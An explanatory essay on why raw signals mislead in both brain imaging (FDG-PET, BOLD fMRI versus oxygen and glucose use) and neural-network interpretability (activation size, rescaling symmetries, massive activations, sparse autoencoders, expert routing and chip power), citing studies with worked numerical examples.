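A PET image consists of small blocks called voxels, but the scanner blurs neighbouring voxels together. *FDG-PET imaging in mild traumatic brain injury* (Byrnes, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) puts the resolution of clinical PET at about 5 to 10 millimetres. A cube 5 millimetres on a side would hold a few million neurons if all of it were cortex, and the scan gives a single rate for all of them. If half of those cells raised their glucose consumption by 10 percent and the other half lowered theirs by the same amount, the rate wouldn't change.

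An ordinary FDG scan also gives only one rate of glucose use for a period of up to an hour. Hahn, Reed and colleagues (2023), in *High-temporal resolution functional PET/MRI*, largely overcame this limit by infusing FDG continuously, so that a change in glucose use changes how steeply the signal climbs. They scanned 35 volunteers, who pressed a button whenever a letter matched the one shown two letters earlier, and divided the data into 3-second frames. Each frame held so few counts that a program had to reduce the noise using similar data nearby, including other frames within a 15-second window. The real time resolution is therefore coarser than 3 seconds, while a neuron's electrical spike lasts about a thousandth of a second.

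Another difficulty is that a mental task changes the brain's energy use very little. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, used MRI to estimate oxygen use in 40 adults. Grey matter consumed about 128 micromoles of oxygen per 100 grams per minute, averaged across conditions. In regions where the BOLD signal rose during mental arithmetic, oxygen use was 3.1 percent higher than during a very easy task. For a region with average baseline use, that is an extra 4 micromoles. An error of a few percent in either measurement could hide the increase or make it look like a decrease.

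### How flow, oxygen and glucose come apart

Blood delivers both oxygen and glucose, and at rest, blood flow, oxygen use and glucose use are nearly interchangeable as measures of activity. During stimulation, however, changes in blood flow and oxygen use can differ widely. In *Focal physiological uncoupling of cerebral blood flow and oxidative metabolism* (1986), Peter Fox and Marcus Raichle used PET with oxygen-15 tracers to compare the two across 30 to 48 brain regions in each of 33 people at rest, and found an average correlation of 0.87. When they stimulated the sense of touch in nine people, blood flow in the part of the brain that responded rose by 29 percent, but oxygen use rose by only 5 percent.

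Two years later the same group also measured glucose, and reported in *Nonoxidative glucose consumption during focal physiologic neural activity* (1988) that neural activity raised glucose uptake by 51 percent and blood flow by 50 percent, but oxygen use again by only 5 percent. Burning one glucose molecule completely takes six oxygen molecules. At rest, the brain consumed 4.1 oxygen molecules for each glucose molecule. If glucose use at rest is set to 1, activity added 0.51 of glucose and about 0.2 of oxygen (5 percent of 4.1), or about 0.4 oxygen molecules for each extra glucose molecule. The extra oxygen could therefore burn at most about 7 percent of the extra glucose.

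Much of the rest probably became lactate. A cell gets about 2 molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, from each molecule of glucose it turns into lactate, compared with about 30 from each molecule it burns completely. With those yields, a 51 percent rise in glucose use and a 5 percent rise in oxygen use would supply only about 9 percent more energy. A researcher who had only a glucose scan could easily conclude that the region's energy supply had risen by half.

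*Breath-hold calibrated fMRI mapping of absolute cerebral metabolic rate of oxygen metabolism*, which used MRI instead of PET, found a smaller gap, with visual stimulation raising blood flow by 16 percent and oxygen use by 12 percent. Researchers disagree about why flow rises more than oxygen use. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* argues that oxygen passes less efficiently from blood to tissue during stimulation, so flow has to rise a lot to deliver a little more oxygen. If so, flow and oxygen use are still linked but don't rise in proportion.

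Blood flow is also an imperfect guide to how much neurons are firing. The Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Link Between Neural Activity and Blood Flow in the Brain* (2026) describes a mouse study whose researchers propose that flow depends on how two groups of brain cells interact. Landemard, one of the researchers, told The Transmitter that the blood signal reflects more than the overall rate of firing. *Simultaneous single-cell calcium imaging of neuronal population activity and brain-wide BOLD fMRI* reports another mouse experiment, which recorded individual neurons during functional MRI. Neurons close to blood vessels were often more active when the local BOLD signal was lower. Neurons farther away varied more, and many were more active when it was higher.

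### Why the BOLD signal can fall when oxygen use rises

Functional MRI works because flow and oxygen use come apart. The three quantities involved obey a simple rule:

oxygen use = blood flow × fraction of oxygen extracted × oxygen content of arterial blood.

In the 1986 experiment, oxygen use rose by 5 percent during stimulation and blood flow rose by 29 percent. The fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood must therefore have fallen to 1.05 ÷ 1.29, or 0.81, of its resting value. If the tissue took 40 percent of the oxygen at rest, it took only about 33 percent during stimulation. The blood leaving the region held more oxygen than before, which raises the BOLD signal. Greater oxygen use by itself lowers the signal, so the signal rises only because the increase in flow more than offsets that effect.

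Epp and colleagues use a standard equation for this balance, called the Davis model:

BOLD change = M × [1 − F^(α − β) × R^β].

Here F is blood flow during the task divided by flow at baseline, and R is the same ratio for oxygen use. M is the largest possible BOLD increase, reached if all the blood were fully oxygenated. The constant α describes how blood volume changes with flow, and β describes how the small vessels affect the signal. Epp and colleagues set M to 5.5 percent, α to 0.23 and β to 1.3.

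With these values, a 5 percent rise in oxygen use and a 29 percent rise in flow increase the BOLD signal by about 1.0 percent. The same rise in oxygen use with no change in flow decreases it by about 0.4 percent. At that level of oxygen use, flow has to rise by about 6 percent before the BOLD signal increases. So a region can use more oxygen and still look less active on a functional MRI map if it extracts the extra oxygen from the same flow of blood.

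### How often does the BOLD signal have the wrong sign?

Epp and colleagues studied how common such reversals are. Their 40 participants solved arithmetic problems and did an easy control task, saying whether a letter was a vowel. Thirty of them also recalled events from their own lives. The researchers estimated oxygen use by combining blood flow, blood volume and R2′, a magnetic property of tissue that depends on how much deoxygenated blood the tissue contains.

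During arithmetic, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to BOLD in about 40 percent of the voxels with a significant BOLD change. Epp and colleagues call these voxels discordant. They made up 31 percent of the voxels where BOLD rose and 66 percent of those where it fell. When the researchers repeated the experiment on ten new people with matched voxel sizes, both shares were 40 percent. For the memory task, 12 percent of voxels were discordant where BOLD rose and 54 percent where it fell.

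In some voxels, the BOLD signal changed in opposite directions during the two main tasks. Recalling a memory raised their BOLD signal by 0.32 percent, their blood flow by 5.9 percent and their oxygen use by 3.5 percent. Arithmetic lowered their BOLD signal by 0.29 percent and their blood flow by 0.5 percent, but their oxygen use rose by 1.7 percent. A researcher who had only the BOLD data would probably have said that these voxels became more active in one task and less active in the other. Discordant voxels extract a smaller share of the available oxygen at baseline, and Epp and colleagues suggest that this lets them take more without extra blood.

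The Technical University of Munich's press release *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025) went beyond the results. It states that an increased signal goes with reduced brain activity in around 40 percent of cases. In the main experiment, the figure for increased signals was 31 percent, and the 40 percent figure covers both increases and decreases. The release also refers to brain activity, but the researchers estimated oxygen use, which is not the same.

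The voxel-level estimates also have a weakness. R2′ was too noisy to compare between tasks in single voxels, so Epp and colleagues calculated its change from the BOLD signal. With the average R2′ and constant blood volume, their formula implies that the tissue extracted about 2.3 percent less of the oxygen when BOLD rose by 0.37 percent. Estimated oxygen use then falls unless measured flow rises by slightly more than 2.3 percent. If the scan misses a real increase in flow, the voxel is classed as discordant even when nothing unusual has happened. Epp and colleagues checked for this kind of error. They got similar maps when they measured R2′ directly, and discordant voxels remained when they kept only voxels with significant changes in flow or oxygen use.

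A 2026 reanalysis of the data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, raised a more basic objection. Epp and colleagues had classified each voxel by the sign of its typical oxygen change across participants, without testing whether that change differed reliably from zero. If a voxel's average change is −5 percent but individual participants range from −50 to +40 percent, the minus sign may mean very little. The reanalysis also cites a simulation by Alex Huth in which BOLD and oxygen use always moved together, but moderate noise still made about 40 percent of voxels look discordant.

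The reanalysis used the 38 participants with complete data and compared arithmetic with the control task. It first followed the original approach and found opposite signs in about 35 percent of voxels. It then counted a voxel as concordant (same sign) or discordant only if its oxygen change was statistically significant across the group:

| Voxels with a significant BOLD change | No significant oxygen change | Concordant | Discordant |
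|---|---|---|---|
| All 19,190 | 77.2% | 17.4% | 5.4% |
| BOLD rose | 73.6% | 26.0% | 0.4% |
| BOLD fell | 83.7% | 1.7% | 14.6% |

A stricter test checked whether the two signs agreed in more participants than expected by chance. Only 65 voxels passed as concordant and 10 as discordant, and the signs agreed in an average of 54 percent of participants.

These results remove most of the support for the 40 percent figure, but they don't show that the BOLD signal is right in the other voxels. One of the reanalysis's reviewers pointed out that a change that isn't significant may be zero or just too small for the study to detect. Another reviewer asked whether the different method of selecting voxels had lowered the number of discordant ones. The first reviewer also mentioned that Chen and colleagues had separately critiqued the original study. Epp and colleagues do not appear to have published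 a reply to the reanalysis.

In both analyses, decreases in the BOLD signal are much harder to interpret than increases. Among the voxels the reanalysis could classify, about 1.5 percent of those where BOLD rose were discordant, compared with about 90 percent of those where it fell. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* lists two quite different explanations for a decrease. Inhibition may reduce blood flow, or neurons may become so active, as in a seizure, that they use oxygen faster than it is supplied.

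### Glucose use where the BOLD signal falls

Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked deactivations*, approached the same problem with the radiotracer FDG. They scanned 22 healthy older adults, average age 73, with PET and MRI at the same time. Each person came in on three days. On one they rested, on another they pressed a button whenever a rotating checkerboard appeared, and on the third they thought of words to complete stems such as HOU. The tasks filled the first half hour of an hour-long scan.

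As expected, both tasks lowered the BOLD signal in the default mode network, a set of regions that includes the posterior cingulate cortex and is most active when people rest, but glucose use did not fall with it. During the word task, average glucose use was higher than at rest in all 248 regions, and the increase was statistically clear in 45 of them. In ten regions, the researchers were at least 95 percent confident both that glucose use had risen and that BOLD had fallen. The checkerboard task gave weaker results. Glucose use clearly rose only in the visual cortex, and only two regions showed both changes at the same level of confidence.

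Blazey and colleagues took the input function from the images instead of from arterial blood, and in some regions they couldn't rule out decreases of up to about 5 percent. Earlier studies with continuous FDG infusion found that glucose use in the default mode network fell during some tasks, such as a version of Tetris, and rose during a working memory task. Those studies compared task and rest within one scan, which avoids differences between days, but they had to model what the FDG signal would have been without the task. An error in that model can produce a false decrease of around 5 percent.

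It isn't clear why glucose use would rise in these regions. Inhibition may increase, but Blazey and colleagues note that GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, accounts for only about 20 percent of the glucose the brain oxidises. The neurons may instead fire more often but less synchronously. Or doing any task could make people more alert and raise metabolism throughout the brain. Average glucose use across the brain was 8.0 percent higher during the word task than at rest, but the uncertainty ranged from a 2.8 percent decrease to a 19.3 percent increase.

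When glucose use changes across the whole brain, a relative map can show a decrease where an absolute map shows an increase. Many researchers make relative maps by dividing each region's FDG uptake by the whole-brain average, which removes differences in dose and body size and doesn't require blood samples. If the brain's glucose use rises by 8 percent and one region's rises by 3 percent, the region's normalised value is 1.03 ÷ 1.08, or about 0.95, so the map shows a decrease of about 5 percent. When Blazey and colleagues normalised their images, decreases appeared in 56 regions for the word task and 36 for the checkerboard task. The maps also looked more like the BOLD maps, although some disagreements remained.

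The normalised maps still show how glucose use is distributed across the brain, which is often what a doctor needs to find a damaged area, and Byrnes and colleagues note that such ratios are highly reproducible. But a ratio can change because the reference changed, including when the reference is the cerebellum or the opposite side of the brain. An absolute rate avoids this problem but requires an input function and a lumped constant.

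BOLD maps are also relative because they show a difference from a baseline the researchers chose. Blazey and colleagues used the gap of about 3 seconds between trials, when participants were still alert and waiting for the next one. Their baseline for glucose was a separate day on which participants rested with their eyes open. A general rise in alertness would raise the glucose measurement but largely cancel out of the BOLD measurement, so the two maps may disagree partly because they compare the task with different kinds of rest.

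## Does a larger activation mean that more work is being done?

Researchers can copy a network's activations exactly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that no biological system allows this much access or control. But an activation has no unit, unlike the rate from a tracer scan. Its size doesn't measure how much work that part of the network is doing, although people may be tempted to read it that way, as they do the bright areas on a brain scan.

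### Neural MRI

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) presents Neural MRI, an open-source tool that is probably the most literal attempt to bring medical imaging to AI. It has five scan modes named after MRI techniques, and its display imitates a radiologist's viewer.

| Mode | What the medical scan shows | What Neural MRI records |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy | Numbers of layers, weights and other parts |
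| T2 | Fluid and swelling | Statistics of the weights, such as layers where they barely vary |
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen during a task | Activations while the network processes a prompt |
| DTI | Nerve tracts, from the way water diffuses along them | How much the output changes when the tool corrupts an activation |
| FLAIR | Lesions that bright fluid would otherwise hide | Oddities, such as neighbouring layers with nearly identical outputs |

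The fMRI mode records the size of the residual stream, the attention between tokens, and the output of each feed-forward block. It draws a map with one cell for each layer and token. Anyone reading the map has to assume that a larger number means more activity.

Neural MRI can also change activations during a run by adding noise, setting them to zero or swapping in values from another run. The weights stay the same, so Jeong compares these changes to a contrast agent that the body clears after the scan. The comparison is right that nothing lasting is left behind, but it fails during the run itself. A contrast agent should make tissue easier to see without changing what the tissue does, while Neural MRI changes the computation on purpose to see whether the answer changes.

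Jeong tried the tool on Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, three small models, with "The capital of France is" as the standard prompt. The first case used Gemma as the reference for a healthy model recalling a fact, and the automated report rated its activations normal. But Gemma's most likely next word was "a", with a probability of 20.7 percent, not "Paris". Although "a" is a reasonable continuation, the reference scan for recalling a fact came from a model that wasn't about to state that fact.

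The second case compared the three models. Gemma's activations were spread evenly over its layers, while Llama's were largest in the first two feed-forward parts and small elsewhere. Jeong concludes that Llama concentrates nearly all its computation in those two parts. Jeong also notes that Llama and Gemma each look abnormal when the other is the reference, and suggests comparing each model with itself instead.

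The remaining cases involved disabling or amplifying one component at a time. None of 30 changes altered Gemma's top prediction. In the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, which does answer "Paris", 8 of 24 changes altered the top prediction. The same kind of training reduced the number of changes that had this effect from 4 to 2 in Llama and left it at 3 in Qwen.

Jeong argues that a scan of a model before further training can predict where it will break afterward. For example, the DTI mode rated Llama's first feed-forward part as highly important, and removing that part wrecked the output both before and after the training. But the DTI mode rates importance by corrupting activations and measuring the change in output, so the removal test comes close to repeating the same measurement. Jeong also based the explanation for the effects of training on the same three model families,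 so it still needs testing on others. Jeong acknowledges that the tool can't diagnose a model by itself and that its scans have no established normal ranges.

### The same output from larger numbers

Jeong's conclusion about Llama goes from the size of activations to the amount of computation. A single neuron is enough to show why this is risky. Suppose it is of the common ReLU type, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If its input is 1, its incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, then

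activation = ReLU(2 × 1) = 2

output = 3 × 2 = 6.

Now multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10:

activation = ReLU(20 × 1) = 20

output = 0.3 × 20 = 6.

The activation is ten times as large, but the output is the same for every input, so no test of the network's behaviour could distinguish the two versions.

Any positive factor works in place of 10, as long as it also multiplies the neuron's bias, a constant added to its input. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this a neuron-wise rescaling symmetry. Because each neuron can have its own factor, even comparisons between activations in the same layer are arbitrary. If one neuron has an activation of 2 and its neighbour has 5, rescaling the first by 10 reverses their order without changing the network's output.

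Many current language models use a more complicated unit called SwiGLU, which multiplies two numbers before applying the outgoing weights. Only one of the two numbers passes through a curved function, so rescaling that one would change the output. The weights that produce the other number can grow by a factor of 10 while the outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, without changing the output.

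Engineers can rotate the residual stream, which mixes its channels (the separate numbers that make up the vector), and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. *QuaRot* (2024) and *DFRot* (2024) use this to compress models, because a rotation can spread an unusually large value over many channels. Suppose a stream has 4,096 channels, with 1,000 in one of them and zero in the rest. A suitable rotation puts about 16 or −16 in every channel (1,000 divided by the square root of 4,096). This removes the one huge activation, but the vector still has a length of 1,000 and the model's output is the same.

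More general mixing can change lengths and angles too. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, mixed the activations within each of two trained image classifiers and undid the mixing in the next layer, so the predictions stayed the same. In the classifier for handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between two images' activations, which measures the angle between them on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by 0.13 on average. Each image kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

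The coordinates a model is written in can affect practical decisions based on its activations. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied a method that uses activations to judge whether a retrieved document contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Karasan rewrote five language models in different coordinates without changing their outputs, and a median of 26 percent of the judgements changed. Repeating the method with new random numbers changed none. The method compares the activations with a shuffled copy, and what the shuffling destroys depends on how information is arranged among the channels. Other scores that rotating the coordinates can't affect separated the documents about as well. Karasan's general rule is that a measure of what a model computes has to stay the same when someone rewrites the model without changing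 what it computes.

### What normalisation removes

Transformers also discard scale as part of their normal operation. Before each attention or feed-forward part, a typical transformer divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its values:

normalised value = value ÷ √(average of the squared values).

For a stream with just two channels, holding 3 and 4, the root mean square is 3.54, and the normalised values are 0.85 and 1.13. A stream holding 30 and 40 gives the same normalised values, so the part that follows receives the same input in both cases. The network normalises the stream once more before turning the final vector into probabilities.

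The size of what a layer adds matters only relative to the length of the stream it is added to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that the length of the stream grows exponentially with depth in several language models. An addition of length 10 can greatly change the direction of an early stream of length 10, but it would barely affect a later one of length 500. A map coloured by raw size would tend to make the late layers look busiest.

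*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that the growth is partly arbitrary. For any set of positive factors, one per layer, another network computes the same function with its stream rescaled by those factors. That network needs a multiplication that a standard transformer lacks, so its architecture is slightly different.

### Could anything play the part of the lumped constant?

In PET, dividing by the lumped constant converts the uptake rate of FDG into the rate for glucose. A neuron's activation can be corrected in a similar way, by multiplying it by the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. In the ReLU example this gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the first version and 20 × 0.3 = 6 for the second, so the arbitrary factor cancels. Dividing by the length of the residual stream vector also accounts for normalisation.

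The corrected activation has a meaningful scale, but it measures only how much the neuron adds to the stream. Later layers may hardly respond to the addition, or may cancel it. A researcher can account for this by multiplying the activation by its gradient, the change in the output per unit change in the activation. The gradient is 3 in the first version and 0.3 in the second, so the product is again 6 in both. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so the product may not accurately predict the effect of switching the neuron off completely.

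Some measurements based on gradients change under rescaling. In the first version, the gradients with respect to the two weights are 3 and 2, which form a vector of length 3.6. In the second, they are 0.3 and 20, which form a vector of length 20. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) checks gradient-based measurements for this problem by rewriting a network without changing its function and measuring it again.

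Researchers could also agree on a standard scale. Cain discusses whitening, which rescales and mixes the activations so that they vary equally in every direction over a chosen dataset. A researcher could then report that an activation is two standard deviations above its average. Like the standardised uptake value in PET, this number is easy to calculate and compare, but it depends on the reference. The same activation would get a different value if the dataset contained code instead of news articles.

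None of these corrections does everything the lumped constant does. Researchers could check the lumped constant against carbon-11 glucose, but they can't calibrate a corrected activation this way because there is no agreed quantity it should equal.

### The largest activations barely depend on the input

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the largest activations are close to constant. If size measured work, they should instead come from the busiest parts of the network. When LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, processed a short sentence, the residual stream after one layer contained about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. At most four were enormous, and the largest was about 2,600. These massive activations always appeared in the same two channels, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

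Over 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6 percent, so it carries very little information about the text. But when the researchers set the four massive activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 percent to 37 percent. Setting them to their average values instead did no noticeable harm, and neither did zeroing the same number of ordinary activations. Massive activations thus seem to work as biases, which are constants that the network needs but that don't depend on the input.

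One likely use of massive activations involves attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head has to divide 100 percent of its attention among the tokens available to it. A head with nothing useful to look up can put most of its attention on a token that contributes very little, called an attention sink, which is usually the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that normalisation turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical vectors, which makes it easy for a head to pick them out. It hardly matters which token comes first, since in seven models more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed there.

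Sun, Canziani and colleagues also traced the values to one or two early blocks, which add them to the residual stream. One or a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The layers in between typically add hundreds or thousands of times less to those channels. A map of the stream's size would therefore show dozens of bright layers, even though only one or two of them added the large values. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same persistence in Qwen3-4B, where the first token's vector stays almost the same across layers and inputs once the massive activation has formed.

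A modest number can trigger a very large activation. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations of around 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B depend on a single channel entering the second feed-forward part. In one example, that channel held 8.8 for the first token, while all the others were below 2. The researchers then fed the same part random numbers. It produced massive activations when they put the largest number in that channel, but not when they put it in either of two others. For large values, the output grows with the square of the trigger, whereas the uptake of a trace dose of FDG grows in proportion to the dose.

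Mao and colleagues dispute part of the explanation that Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave for this amplification, because it relies on an approximation that held in only one of the six models they examined. Either way, the amplification suggests another reading of Jeong's scan of Llama-3.2-3B, a larger relative of LLaMA-3.2-1B. The model's activations were largest in the first two feed-forward parts, and some of that activation may come from producing a constant and have little to do with France.

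How much a model depends on its massive activations varies widely. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing test on many models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. These are some of their results on text from Wikipedia:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
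|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that distinguishes the models that collapse from those that are barely affected. Activation size doesn't seem to distinguish them, since activations in Gemma-3 models can be too large for a common 16-bit number format and turn into infinities.

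Training experiments also show that a model can do without these very large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of models with 7 billion weights, changing one design choice at a time. Their standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Removing weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and slightly worsened the perplexity to 10.4. Adding a second normalisation step after each part reduced the largest activation to 520 and slightly improved the perplexity to 9.8. The zeroing tests therefore show that a particular trained model relies on these values, not that predicting text requires them.

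*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) proposed another way to reduce them, which is to give each head a gate that can turn down its output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reviews the results. The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also shrank the activations but left 30.1 percent of attention on the first token, so sinks don't depend entirely on massive activations. The tests covered texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and some newer models handle far longer ones. In November 2026, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reported that gating also reduced both effects in a much smaller model, Pythia-410M.

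### Several features in one activation

Even a well-calibrated activation could be hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as only a few are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and the activations are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

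For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

feature A = (1, 0)

feature B = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature C = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only A is active, with a strength of 2, the neurons hold (2, 0). We can estimate each feature's strength by multiplying the activations by the feature's vector, number by number, and adding up the results. This gives 2 for A and −1 for both B and C. If we treat negative results as zero, the estimates are correct. If A and B are both active with a strength of 1, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87), and the same method gives only 0.5 for each. If all three are active with a strength of 1, the vectors cancel and both neurons hold zero, just as they do when no feature is active.

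A PET voxel also mixes many neurons, but they are in different places, and a sharper scanner could in principle separate them. Superposed features share artificial neurons, whose activations researchers can already read exactly, so better resolution wouldn't help. Features can also cancel one another, as in the example, while cells in a voxel can only add to the total glucose used.

Sparse autoencoders try to separate the mixture by using the assumption that few features are active at a time. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns a vector of activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, holds a dictionary with one vector for each feature and rebuilds the activations:

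reconstruction = strength 1 × vector 1 + strength 2 × vector 2 + …

In a common version, training adjusts both halves over a very large number of examples to minimise

squared reconstruction error + penalty × sum of the strengths.

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few features. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would learn the three directions. Given (0.5, 0.87), it could recover A and B at close to full strength, but no autoencoder could recover the three features from (0, 0).

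Afterwards, a researcher looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and tries to name the feature. Activation strengths still have no natural unit, because doubling a dictionary vector and halving its strength gives the same reconstruction. Researchers often fix every vector at a length of 1, which makes strengths easier to compare but doesn't make a strength of 5 mean five units of a concept.

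The reconstructions also lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues describe a test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. Much of the size and direction of the errors can be predicted from the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder systematically misses something.

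The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training data. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have them. Even a clearly named feature can miss inputs that its name covers. In a problem called feature absorption, a feature that seems to represent words beginning with "e" may stay at zero for "elephant" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for elephants.

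## Does energy or computing time show what a network is doing?

The energy and time a chip uses for a calculation have units, unlike activation size. In the brain, energy use is informative because active tissue uses more fuel and local blood flow adjusts, though flow and metabolism don't always rise together. A similar measurement would work on a language model only if the parts that matter most for a particular word used more energy or took longer than the rest.

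### The same arithmetic for every token

In most cases they don't. A dense transformer is one that uses all its weights for every token. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so

operations per token ≈ 2 × number of weights.

A model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations whether it is producing an easy word such as "the" or the last digit of a difficult sum. Even a neuron with an activation of zero takes as much computation as any other, because standard matrix multiplication normally multiplies by zeros too.

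The formula leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare each token with earlier ones. In a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers and 8,192 channels, this adds about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token. The addition is negligible after 1,000 tokens, at 2.6 billion operations, but after 100,000 tokens it reaches 262 billion, which is more than the weights require. The total also depends on the length of the answer, since the model repeats the whole calculation for each token it generates. Both effects depend on the number of tokens and not on what they mean.

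Some systems use less computation on easy tokens. *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes early exit, in which the model stops at a layer where a readout already gives the output. The computing time for a token would then carry some information about that token.

A more common exception is the mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with many separate ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which each token uses four, or about 3 percent. Every token still gets four experts, so an easy word takes as much computation as a hard one, and only the choice of experts varies.

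### What expert routing reveals

A record of which experts ran resembles a brain map more closely than the other measurements in this section do, because it shows different parts working on different inputs. It would be easy to interpret if each expert handled one subject, such as medicine or French.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this idea on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then grouped the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for randomly assigned features. The experts therefore have some theme, but each serves many unrelated purposes, much as single neurons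 do.

Routing is still partly predictable. Lasy and colleagues wrote a description of each expert that combined its features, then asked a language model to predict from the description when the expert would run. These descriptions scored 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens each expert usually received.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain why expert usage is hard to interpret. The router multiplies a token's vector by a fixed matrix, so similar vectors go to similar experts, but very different vectors can also go to the same experts. When different models answered the same maths question, their expert use overlapped by about 60 percent, no more than for entirely different questions. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about everyday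 life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

The busiest experts may be the least informative. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small group of experts handled most of the routing in every subject tested. That group seemed to deal with syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less busy experts dealt with specialised knowledge.

Training also distorts the usage record. Developers usually add a penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly, because otherwise a few experts would get nearly all the work and the rest would get little training. Lasy and colleagues point out that when a small training batch contains mostly medical text, the penalty pushes the router to scatter that text across all the experts. Tao and colleagues describe a failure in which training lowered the penalty while the real imbalance grew. An expert's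 workload therefore partly reflects how the developers balanced the load, whereas nothing forces brain regions to use equal amounts of glucose.

### Why chip power depends on the data

The same arithmetic can use different amounts of energy. A chip represents numbers as bits, and its circuits use extra energy when a bit switches between 0 and 1. If a circuit handles the number 5 (0101 in binary) twice in a row, none of the four input bits switches, but if 10 (1010) follows 5, all four switch.

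Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how input values affect the power drawn by an NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI. They multiplied matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, using high-precision numbers. When every entry in a matrix had the same value, the chip drew an average of 239 watts. When the entries were random, it drew 398 watts, or 67 percent more, and ran about 4 percent slower. Each multiplication took about 8.8 trillion operations in both cases, but used roughly 108 joules with identical values and 188 joules with random ones.

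The arrangement of the numbers also affected power use. Bhalachandra and colleagues filled half of each matrix with random values and half with zeros. Power was lower when the random values sat together in large blocks and rose as they were mixed more evenly with the zeros. The most even mixture drew as much power as a fully random matrix. They concluded that energy depends more on how the values change from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves.

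Data can also affect speed. Tao and colleagues noticed this by accident when they compared two ways of moving data between chips. One method seemed faster, but the two tests had filled the experts' weights with different kinds of numbers, and the advantage disappeared when both used the same kind. They then timed matrix multiplications on a single NVIDIA B300, a newer chip, changing only the values of the weights. Their tests included a grouped version, which performs several multiplications at once, as a mixture-of-experts layer does.

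| Weight values | Grouped multiplication (milliseconds) | Single large multiplication (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.1 | 24.7 |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.7 | 25.8 |
| Random signs, same size | 26.0 | 24.2 |
| All the same value | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| All zero | 18.9 | 19.4 |

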